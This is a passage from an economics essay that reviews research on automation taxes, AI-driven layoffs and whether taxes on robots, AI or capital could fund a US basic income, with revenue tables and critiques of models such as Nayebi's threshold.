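Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi (2025) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too fast when the people they replace need a long time to find new work and cannot borrow in the meantime. Suppose automating a job costs the worker $10,000 in pay this year and raises output by $11,000 next year. Investors who require a 5 per cent return value next year's gain at about $10,500 today, so the firm goes ahead. A worker without savings may miss rent this year, and might value a dollar now as much as $1.25 next year. To that worker, the $11,000 is worth only $8,800 today, so they would be worse off even if they received all of it.

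Beraja and Zorzi therefore recommend slowing automation while workers move between jobs, even if the government does not care about inequality. The tax would be temporary, because the problem ends once people have found new work. Their argument assumes the government cannot get enough money to displaced workers directly. They find that slowing automation still helps when social insurance is generous, but a large existing basic income would weaken the case, since fewer people would need to borrow.

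### The AI Layoff Trap

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that automation can go so far that it hurts the firms themselves, because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving, but the worker's lost spending reduces sales at every firm in the industry. With N equal firms, each firm loses only 1/N of the sales that its own layoffs destroy.

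Their illustrative values are easier to follow with a wage of $50,000. AI does the same job for $15,000, so the cost saving, s, is $35,000. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their old pay through new jobs or benefits, and they would have spent half of the missing $35,000 on the industry's products. The demand lost per automated job, ℓ, is therefore $17,500. Fitting AI into the business also costs money, and this cost rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $50,000 for the last. Writing k for that $50,000, the share of jobs that each firm automates is

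(s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

while the share that would give the firms the highest joint profit is

(s − ℓ) ÷ k

The joint optimum is to automate 35 per cent of jobs, however many firms there are. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated job makes each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates, which brings automation down to 35 per cent. Without the tax, automation exceeds the optimum by more as the number of firms grows, as the table shows.

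| Firms in the industry | Share of jobs automated without a tax | Corrective tax per automated job | Yearly gain in profit per original job, without a tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $0 | $3,060 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $8,750 | $2,300 |
| 7 | 65% | $15,000 | $810 |
| Very many | 70% | $17,500 | $0 |

With very many firms, automation is twice the joint optimum and the corrective tax is 35 per cent of the wage. The firms earn no more than they would without AI. No firm can gain by automating less on its own, because it would still lose sales when its rivals lay off workers and would give up its own cost savings.

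Most other policies have little or no effect on how much firms automate. A tax on profits and a basic income have none, as explained earlier. If higher spending from a basic income attracted new firms, it could even make the problem worse, because each firm would then bear a smaller share of the lost sales. Giving workers shares in their companies helps slightly. With seven firms, automation would be 61 per cent even if workers received all the profits. Firms could agree to automate less, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and none could easily check how much the others had automated. Retraining and wage insurance work better, because they raise the share of pay that displaced workers recover and so reduce ℓ.

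The tax office would have to know how many tasks each firm had automated. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and audits of firms' purchases. Counting automated tasks would be hard with AI, which Faivre and Cen describe as intangible, mobile and embedded in many different services. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a country acting alone could push automation abroad.

### Where the lost spending goes

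The early published replies mostly accept the argument. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, reads it as Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which each firm does what it needs to survive and together they undermine the economy they depend on. Santens (2026), in an essay on a four-day working week, supports the tax but disputes the finding on basic income, which he has long campaigned for. He would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or a dividend for displaced workers. The original paper's abstract has appeared in two versions. One states that "only" an automation tax can solve the problem, while the one Ganz quotes leaves out "only" and limits the model to a "transitioning economy".

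The analyst Gerard MacDonell raised a more serious objection before these replies, in response to Citrini Research's February 2026 essay about an AI-driven slump. Finviz quotes his answer that "production generates income", which somebody receives and will probably spend. In the example, the displaced worker loses $35,000, but the firm saves $35,000 and the AI supplier receives $15,000. If the owners and the supplier's staff spent as much of each extra dollar as the worker did, total spending would not fall. It falls only to the extent that they save more, and a central bank could offset part of the fall by cutting interest rates.

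Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners who spend part of their profits in the industry. If owners spend half, seven firms automate 61 per cent of jobs instead of 65, and the joint optimum stays at 35 per cent. But they do not count the AI supplier's spending. They argue that the problem would be larger in a model with many industries, because layoffs in one industry cut sales in all the others. By the same reasoning, spending by owners and AI suppliers would also reach the other industries.

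The assumption about output is harder to defend. In the basic model, an automated task produces exactly as much as a worker would, and every firm always produces at full capacity. If spending on the industry falls by 10 per cent, the same goods sell for 10 per cent less. The firms lose revenue and their customers save the same amount, but the calculation of joint profit leaves out the customers' saving. When Falk and Tsoukalas let AI produce more per task, the joint optimum does not move, because they measure it in money and the lower price cancels the extra output. They concede that this understates how much more people can consume.

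Under the same assumption, firms cannot pass the tax on, because the price depends only on how much customers spend. The corrective tax is highest in industries with many small competitors. In practice, owners in these industries earn little more than the normal return, so this is where consumers are most likely to pay the tax.

The result also depends on how much pay displaced workers recover. Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that past layoffs caused large and lasting losses, including a 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan that found long-term losses of about 25 per cent of earnings among experienced US workers. That corresponds to a recovery of 75 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the example. At the higher rate, with seven firms, the corrective tax falls from $15,000 to about $5,400 per automated job, and the joint optimum rises from 35 to 57.5 per cent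 of jobs. New jobs that go to other people would reduce the lost spending further. If automation raised total pay, the corrective tax in the model would become a subsidy. However, losses from AI could be larger than those from past layoffs, because AI might reduce demand for the same skills at many employers at once.

Letting wages fall does not remove the problem in the model. Lower wages make automation less attractive, but each firm still bears only 1/N of the lost sales it causes. Falk and Tsoukalas point out that wages would have to fall almost to the cost of AI to stop automation altogether, leaving workers poor even if they kept their jobs.

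Erhan Bayraktar, in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, tests the wider claim that automation can leave people with less to spend. In his model, prices and wages adjust freely, and households save and own shares. He compares the long-run economy with and without automation under two sets of assumptions. In the pessimistic set, low-skilled workers lose most of their paid tasks and find it harder to move into skilled work, old equipment becomes obsolete quickly, and few households own the resulting rents. Consumption and the capital stock are then lower than without automation. In the optimistic set, productivity grows faster, fewer workers are exposed to automation, and ownership is broader, so both are higher.

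Bayraktar calls the pessimistic assumptions a stress test. Under them, firms choose about half of the model's maximum level of automation. At that level, productivity rises by roughly 9 per cent, while low-skilled workers lose about 80 per cent of their paid tasks. Equipment loses more than 18 per cent of its value each year, compared with 6 per cent without automation. Even then, reversing only the assumption about moving into skilled work raises consumption substantially. A rough comparison with current US data puts the economy near the boundary between the two cases, so the data do not yet show whether slowing automation would raise or lower consumption.

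### Stopping machines or collecting money

Like Gates's plan, these recommended taxes involve a conflict between protecting jobs and raising money. Acemoglu and colleagues aim their tax at tasks that machines do only slightly more cheaply than people. If only those tasks were taxed, firms would give them back to workers and the government would collect nothing. The government could raise money by also taxing the packing robot, but their model gives no reason to discourage the use of that machine.

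Falk and Tsoukalas's tax can raise a lot of money if AI saves firms enough. With seven firms and a saving of $35,000 per job, firms still automate 35 per cent of jobs and pay $15,000 on each. That raises $5,250 per original job, close to the most that any tax rate could raise in the example. If AI saves only $10,000 per job, the 20 per cent saving that *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* initially assumes, firms would automate 15 per cent of jobs without the tax and none with it. The tax would then work as intended but raise no money for a basic income.

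Spending the tax revenue on retraining or wage insurance reduces the lost demand, so the corrective tax can come down over time. A basic income helps everyone but does not reduce the lost demand in the model. Santens's exemptions would reduce the revenue further, since a company that adopted a four-day week would owe nothing.

Guerreiro and colleagues' recommended tax ends when today's routine workers retire, Beraja and Zorzi's ends when displaced workers have found new jobs, and Costinot and Werning's may shrink as automation spreads. But people would expect a basic income to continue for life, and they would need it most after automation had spread. A government could use a temporary tax to slow automation and a separate profits tax with full expensing to pay for the basic income.

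## How much basic income the tax can pay for

A basic income of $1,000 a month for every US adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, since roughly 267 million adults would each receive $12,000. That is 10 per cent of a GDP of about $32 trillion, and more than three-fifths of the $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in fiscal 2025. Deducting the payment from Social Security benefits, which nearly 70 million people receive, would save up to $800 billion, but most pensioners would then gain nothing.

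### What each tax would raise

US firms installed about 34,200 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. At the $100,000 price in the earlier examples, they cost $3.4 billion. That price is realistic because the federation's worldwide figures imply about $31,000 for the machine alone, and Leone found that services make up two-thirds of what a factory pays.

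The bases for AI are larger and less certain. In early 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion that year, most of it in AI data centres and some of it abroad. The table uses a round $600 billion for the United States. Revenue from AI models is changing too fast for a firm figure, so the table assumes $200 billion. For the corporate tax, it uses the Congressional Budget Office's December 2024 estimate that each percentage point added to the rate raises about $14 billion a year.

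| Tax | Yearly base | Yearly revenue | Per adult per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% levy on robot purchases | $3.4 billion | $0.34 billion | $0.11 |
| 10% levy on AI model revenue | $200 billion | $20 billion | $6 |
| 10% levy on AI data-centre investment | $600 billion | $60 billion | $19 |
| 28% corporate tax instead of 21% | All taxable corporate profit | $95 billion | $30 |

The estimated revenue from the four taxes would pay each adult $55 a month. That figure is too high, because the estimates for the three levies are based on no change in behaviour. Firms would also deduct the levies from their taxable profit, so the corporate tax, at its new rate of 28 per cent, would collect up to 28 cents less for every dollar the levies raised.

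Larger AI sales would not close the gap soon. A 10 per cent levy on AI revenue could fund the whole basic income only if that revenue reached $32 trillion, the size of today's economy. All corporations together earn roughly $4 trillion a year before tax, so to fund it from profits instead, the government would have to take 80 per cent of those profits on top of existing taxes.

The extra 20 per cent tax on Nvidia's rent, meaning its profit above a normal return, would raise about $54 billion a year at current profits, enough to pay each adult $17 a month. That is almost as much as a levy on every AI data centre in the country would raise, and the tax on rent would do far less to discourage firms from building data centres.

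### What happens at higher rates

A government cannot make up for a small tax base by raising the rate indefinitely, because firms buy fewer machines as the tax rises. The next table shows a strong and a mild response, starting from $3.4 billion of robot purchases. In the strong case, purchases react as they appeared to in South Korea, with each further 2.6 per cent added to the price cutting them by another 28 per cent. In the mild case, the price elasticity is 1.3.

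| Levy | Purchases left, strong response | Revenue, strong response | Purchases left, mild response | Revenue, mild response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | $53 million | 97% | $67 million |
| 5% | 54% | $92 million | 94% | $160 million |
| 8% | 37% | $101 million | 90% | $248 million |
| 10% | 29% | $99 million | 88% | $302 million |
| 20% | 8% | $57 million | 79% | $540 million |

With the strong response, revenue peaks at a levy of about 8 per cent, which raises 38 cents a year per adult. (The 11 per cent peak mentioned earlier assumed an elasticity rounded to 10.) The Korean estimate probably overstates the response, but even with the mild response, a 20 per cent levy would raise only about $2 a year per adult.

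The response matters more for data centres because more revenue is at stake. If investment in them fell as sharply as Korean robot purchases did, a 10 per cent levy would raise $17 billion instead of $60 billion. AI companies in a hurry for computing power might hardly react at first, but over several years they could build in Canada or the Gulf and serve American customers from there.

These figures leave out the payroll and income tax the government keeps collecting when a levy prevents a layoff. If a warehouse responds to a 10 per cent levy on robots by keeping a sorter who costs it $50,000 a year and would otherwise be out of work, the government continues to collect almost $12,000 a year at the rates Acemoglu and colleagues use. That is more than the $10,000 it would have collected once from the levy on the robot. If the sorter would have found a similar job elsewhere, the government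 gains very little by preventing the purchase.

### When consumers pay

Suppose an automation tax raises all prices by 5 per cent. A household that used to spend $20,000 a year pays $1,000 more for the same goods, and one that spent $100,000 pays $5,000 more. If the government collects the whole $6,000 and shares it equally, each household receives $3,000, which leaves the first $2,000 better off and the second $2,000 worse off. Even though consumers pay the whole tax, it moves money from the household that spends more to the one that spends less.

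The poorer household might buy more of the goods whose prices rise fastest. But the prices it pays would have to rise by 15 per cent, three times the average increase, to use up the $3,000.

A plain consumption tax of 5 per cent would have the same effect on the two households. The two taxes differ when some of the price increase does not become revenue. Some factories might go back to more expensive hand work, as in the mug example, and customers would then pay more while the government collected nothing. In Leone's model of a robot tax, most of the price increase pays for higher wages. Those wages help the workers who receive them, but the government cannot share them with everyone else.

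| Revenue from the $6,000 that customers pay | Household spending $20,000 | Household spending $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | Gains $2,000 | Loses $2,000 |
| $4,000 | Gains $1,000 | Loses $3,000 |
| $2,000 | Breaks even | Loses $4,000 |
| Nothing | Loses $1,000 | Loses $5,000 |

A government that wanted only to fund a basic income would therefore choose the consumption tax, because firms would still use the cheapest way to make each product and almost all of the price increase would become revenue. Some of that revenue would go on existing programmes whose payments rise with consumer prices. US Social Security, for example, costs about $1.6 trillion a year, so a 5 per cent rise in prices would add about $80 billion.

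Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a 37.5 per cent consumption tax could replace all US taxes, which raise about 25 per cent of output. At that ratio, the full basic income, worth 10 per cent of output, would need a consumption tax of roughly 15 per cent on top of today's taxes. That tax would push up prices, so $1,000 would buy only about what $870 buys today. To keep its purchasing power, the payment would need a tax of nearly 18 per cent.

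That rate is optimistic because it applies to all consumption, including medical care that insurers pay for and the rental value of homes that people own. If the tax covered only half of consumption, the rate would need to be about 35 per cent. Many households would get much of their tax back as basic income, so the net amount moving between households would be far smaller than $3.2 trillion.

Korinek and Lockwood also suggest a progressive consumption tax. People would report their income, subtract what they saved that year, and pay tax on the rest, at a rate that rises with the amount. A household that spent $100,000 would then pay more than five times as much tax as one that spent $20,000, which is not possible with a sales tax collected at the till.

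### Revenue when income moves from wages to profits

Supporters of an AI-funded basic income often expect economic growth to pay for much of it. Under the rapid-growth projection summarised by TaxProf Blog, federal revenue in 2030 would be as much as $216 billion higher. If the government spent all of that on a basic income, each adult would get about $67 a month. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, estimates the gain at $1 trillion a year by 2036 under an optimistic scenario. That would pay each adult about $300 a month, but it is less than the $1.8 trillion the government borrowed in fiscal 2025.

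Growth raises less tax revenue if it moves income away from workers. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, calculate that individual income and payroll taxes supplied 84 per cent of federal revenue in 2024. They count all of that as revenue from labour. Korinek and Lockwood put labour's share at only about three quarters, because they attribute about a fifth of the individual income tax to business and investment income.

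Price and Suresh simulate AI replacing all workers and AI replacing 10 per cent of them. The result depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and on whether AI suppliers charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. Even if the workers find jobs with similar pay, the temporary loss of tax revenue is as large as in a recession. Revenue falls most when highly paid office jobs disappear, because they provide a large share of income tax.

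Suppose a law firm with market power uses AI, at almost no cost, to do work that used to earn a partner the top $100,000 of her salary. She paid the top income tax rate of 37 per cent on that money. The firm now reports it as profit and pays 21 per cent, so the government collects $21,000 instead of $37,000. This gap is why Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match those on labour.

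That comparison exaggerates the gap for some owners. If the firm pays out the remaining $79,000 as dividends, a rich shareholder owes up to 23.8 per cent of that in tax, which brings the total tax to almost $40,000. But a company can delay the dividend tax by keeping the profit. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) also notes that retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold much of the country's capital on favourable tax terms.

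If competing suppliers sell AI at cost, the lawyers have to pass on the $100,000 to their clients through lower fees, so nobody reports it as profit and a higher corporate tax would collect nothing from it. A consumption tax would still collect revenue when the clients spent their savings on something else, as long as total spending held up. Price and Suresh warn that falling prices could reduce total spending (GDP in dollars), and tax revenue with it, even if the economy produced as much as before. They recommend that the government be ready to support spending, and they want a robust source of funding in place before it starts a universal income.

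ITIF (2026) considers a collapse in revenue unlikely because it expects displaced workers to move to other occupations. In its model, tax revenue would drop below its starting level only if labour's share of income fell to about 21 per cent by the tenth year. This is some reassurance about today's budget, but paying for a basic income would require revenue to rise by about three-fifths.

### Nayebi's threshold

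The best-known calculation of how capable AI must become to fund a basic income is by Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* He assumes that AI makes machines more productive at tasks they can already do, and that it creates no new jobs. The government taxes the resulting income from capital and pays it out. Written in a shorter form, his condition is that AI's productivity, measured as a multiple of today's automation, must reach at least

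threshold = (b ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × R))^σ

The variable b is the cost of the payment as a share of GDP, which Nayebi sets at 11 per cent for $12,000 per adult in 2024. Θ is the share of AI's capital income that the government captures, which he sets at 14.5 per cent based on the effective US corporate tax rate. The variable c is the share of that income spent on running AI and complying with rules, and he sets it at 60 per cent after looking at OpenAI's costs. The elasticity σ measures how easily one kind of task can replace another, and he sets it at 0.66.

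R is the share of GDP that automated capital would earn at today's capability. Nayebi derives it from the share of tasks that machines can do (42 per cent), the value of capital (about 3.3 years of output) and general productivity. With his numbers, R is about 14 per cent and the threshold is 5.6 times today's automation productivity, or between about 4.8 and 7.6 times depending on running costs. A payment of 5 per cent of GDP would require automation productivity only 3.3 times today's level.

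An earlier version of Nayebi's paper estimated when AI might cross the threshold, from about 2028 if its capability doubled every year to 2052 if it doubled every ten years. The latest version leaves out the dates, calls the exercise a stress test, and compares countries. If the government captures a third of AI's capital income, the threshold falls to 3.2. Each further increase in the government's share lowers the threshold by less, so Nayebi concludes that a country does not need to nationalise its AI companies.

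The formula is inconsistent with the government's budget. If 60 per cent of capital income goes on costs and the government takes 14.5 per cent of the rest, it receives 5.8 cents for each dollar of capital income. To collect 11 per cent of GDP, it would need capital income worth 190 per cent of GDP, and no economy can pay its owners of capital more than it produces. The table applies the same test to some of the tax rates that Nayebi uses to represent different countries.

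| Tax system | Share the government captures | Nayebi's threshold | Capital income needed, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, federal corporate tax | 9% | 7.7 | 306% |
| United States, effective federal corporate tax | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% |
| Norway, business income tax | 22% | 4.2 | 125% |
| Japan, effective rate on large companies | 29.7% | 3.5 | 93% |
| One-third benchmark | 33% | 3.2 | 83% |

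Capital income exceeds 100 per cent of GDP once AI's productivity passes about 3.6 times today's level, so the headline result of 5.6 times is outside the range the model can describe. Even under the one-third benchmark, wages would make up only 17 per cent of output.

The cause is that Nayebi represents greater capability as a greater weight on automated tasks in production, whereas models usually treat more productive machines as a larger effective amount of capital. Because the tasks cannot easily replace one another, a greater weight on automated tasks means the economy needs more machine work for the same output. With the same machines and workers, doubling AI's capability therefore reduces output by about 36 per cent in his calibration. He considered multiplying capital directly but rejected it because capability would then matter less. In that version, with capital still worth 3.3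 years of output, capital's share of income would fall from 14 to about 6 per cent at 5.6 times today's productivity, for much the same reason that software becomes nearly worthless in Growiec and colleagues' model.

The treatment of competition has a similar flaw. Nayebi adds monopoly profit to the other income from capital, so the threshold is lower when fewer firms sell AI. His formula gives about 3.4 for a monopoly, 4.5 for two firms and 5.4 for ten. He calls this a result about public revenue, not an argument for monopoly. But with the demand elasticity of 1 that he uses, the monopolist's pure profit alone equals the whole of GDP, so the size of the effect in the model is not informative. It is still reasonable to expect that more competition would leave less profit to tax.

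Nayebi also uses "AI rents" for all of AI's capital income, including the normal return. He fixes saving at 22 per cent of output whatever the tax rate, so investors in the model don't respond to a higher rate. He acknowledges that a real tax might deter investment or push it abroad, in which case the government's actual share would rise by less than the rate set in law.

The revenue from a tax on capital income, as a share of GDP, is the tax rate multiplied by capital's share of GDP after depreciation. In the Cobb-Douglas example with a 4 per cent return, that share was 13.3 per cent, so paying for a basic income worth 10 per cent of GDP would take a 75 per cent tax. If automation raised the share to 40 per cent, a 25 per cent tax would be enough. Both rates would be on top of existing taxes, and both ignore any fall in investment. AI could make the basic income affordable by shifting a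 lot of income from workers to capital, but those workers would need much of the money just to replace what they lost.

### Two models that choose the tax

In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, Nakatani and Miyamoto study which tax a government should use if automation becomes cheaper. They compare four taxes in a model of the US economy with unskilled workers, skilled workers and capitalists. They make automation 50 per cent more productive, change one tax at a time and let the economy settle. Any spare revenue goes to unskilled workers, whom the machines replace.

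| Tax | Starting rate | Best rate after automation | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | 2.2% | 0% | 0.13% |
| Robots | 0% | 0% | None |
| Unskilled workers' wages | 18.4% | 12.2% | 0.16% |
| Consumption | 5.3% | 3.8% | 0.33% |

The best policy for average welfare is to cut the consumption tax, but the cut leaves unskilled workers worse off. The government stops at 3.8 per cent because it has no extra payments left to take from them. If robots can replace unskilled workers very easily, the best policy is instead to raise the consumption tax and give these workers the revenue.

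Nakatani and Miyamoto's finding that the best tax on capital is zero depends on the very low starting rate of 2.2 per cent. When they start with equal taxes on capital and labour, the best rate on capital is positive. They also tax monopoly profits at the same rate as other capital income. Sellers in the model charge 21 per cent above cost, so pure profit makes up about 17 per cent of output. Nakatani and Miyamoto don't test a separate tax on that profit, but in the model a rate of 58 per cent would raise 10 per cent of output without discouraging investment.

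Atolia and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about capital. In their model, workers are the majority and choose the taxes, and only workers receive the payments. They vote for a 45 per cent tax on capital income and a 9 per cent tax on wages, compared with about 32 and 23 per cent in recent US data. The payments come to 14.6 per cent of output, rising to 18.2 per cent after a wave of automation. A separate robot tax does not help workers in the model. The payments replace today's cash benefits, which were 17.4 per cent of output in the data.

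Once the economy has adjusted to the high tax, output is about 6 per cent lower and wages 13 per cent lower than under current taxes. Workers consume slightly less and work 5 per cent more. They still vote for the tax because they gain during the years before capital has shrunk, and they care less about the distant future than owners do. Nakatani and Miyamoto compare only economies that have finished adjusting, so their method would include the loss but not the early gain.

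In the long run, the payment equals workers' impatience, the rate at which they discount the future, multiplied by the capital stock. Atolia and colleagues set this rate at 6 per cent for workers and 4 per cent for owners. If workers were as patient as owners, the paper's formulas would give a capital tax of 37 per cent and payments of about 11 per cent of output. That would still match the cost of $1,000 a month, but only if the basic income replaced existing benefits.

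When automation begins, the workers temporarily lower the capital tax so that owners invest faster. Compared with leaving taxes unchanged, this raises workers' welfare by 0.7 per cent and owners' by 21.6 per cent. Atolia and colleagues suggest this may help explain why many technology entrepreneurs like the idea of a basic income.

### Token taxes on final use

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, adopt Korinek and Lockwood's exemption for business use and would tax tokens only when a consumer buys them. The tax would be a percentage added to the AI company's bill, so a 10 per cent tax on $1 of tokens would raise 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect it, even if the model ran elsewhere. They do not estimate revenue, and they leave the effects on prices and lost sales to future research.

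With the exemption, the tax would raise very little. If consumers accounted for a quarter of the assumed $200 billion of AI revenue, a 10 per cent tax would raise $5 billion, or $19 a year per adult. It would raise nothing from free chatbots. A 10 per cent tax on all consumption would raise about $2.1 trillion on Korinek and Lockwood's broad base.

Exempting businesses also fits badly with the reason Irwin and colleagues give for the tax, which is that AI may replace workers and shrink the tax base. An insurer that replaced its call centre with AI would owe no tax on it, while a student who paid for a chatbot would. If the government taxed the insurer too, it would collect more, but it would also cause the cascading taxes and lost investment that led Korinek and Lockwood to exempt businesses.

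Companies can misreport how many tokens they use, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the count. If that fails, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and inspect the model itself as a last resort. They concede that only inspection would work for now. The same sentence can also take more tokens in one language than in another, so each language would need its own rate. An ordinary percentage tax on sales would avoid much of this work, because the tax office could check the customer's bill without counting tokens.

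A company that runs a freely available model on its own computers sends no bill. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies, but most would be businesses, which the tax exempts anyway.

### Public shareholdings

Governments could also own part of the companies that profit from AI. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public investment funds as insurance, since their returns stay modest if AI disappoints and grow if it transforms the economy. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider public ownership alongside taxation in four long-run scenarios for the US federal budget. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) list a public stake in AI companies as one use of the government's power to tax.

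How much the fund can earn depends on how the government gets the shares. If it buys them at the market price, that price already includes the profit investors expect, so the government earns a normal return, and more only if AI companies do better than expected. If it borrows the money, it also has to pay interest out of that return. To collect rent that the market already expects, it would have to take shares without paying, as in the one-time stock tax that Senator Sanders has proposed.

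Unlike a corporate tax, a share in the parent company gives the public part of its worldwide profit, so the company cannot reduce the public's portion by recording its income in Ireland. But the fund receives cash only when the company pays dividends or the fund sells shares, and a growing company may reinvest its profit for years.

The payments would be small at first. At current profits, a 10 per cent stake in Nvidia would entitle the public to about $25 billion a year in after-tax profits, or $92 per adult. A 10 per cent stake in a group of AI companies worth $20 trillion could pay each adult about $25 a month if the fund spent 4 per cent of its value each year. Paying $1,000 a month at that rate would require a fund of $80 trillion, more than all listed US companies were worth at the end of 2025.

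Places with smaller populations and large rents can fund much more per person. Norway's oil fund holds roughly $2 trillion for fewer than six million people, so spending 3 per cent of it a year comes to about $11,000 per person, although Norway puts the money into its public budget and pays no dividend. Alaska does pay a dividend from its oil fund, which came to $1,000 per eligible resident in 2025, or one month of the basic income priced here.

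A fund that holds mostly AI shares would also lose value if the AI boom ended, perhaps just as people needed the payment most. Singapore reduces this kind of risk with a rule that, according to Nayebi, lets the government spend up to half of the long-run return it expects on its reserves, regardless of how they performed that year.
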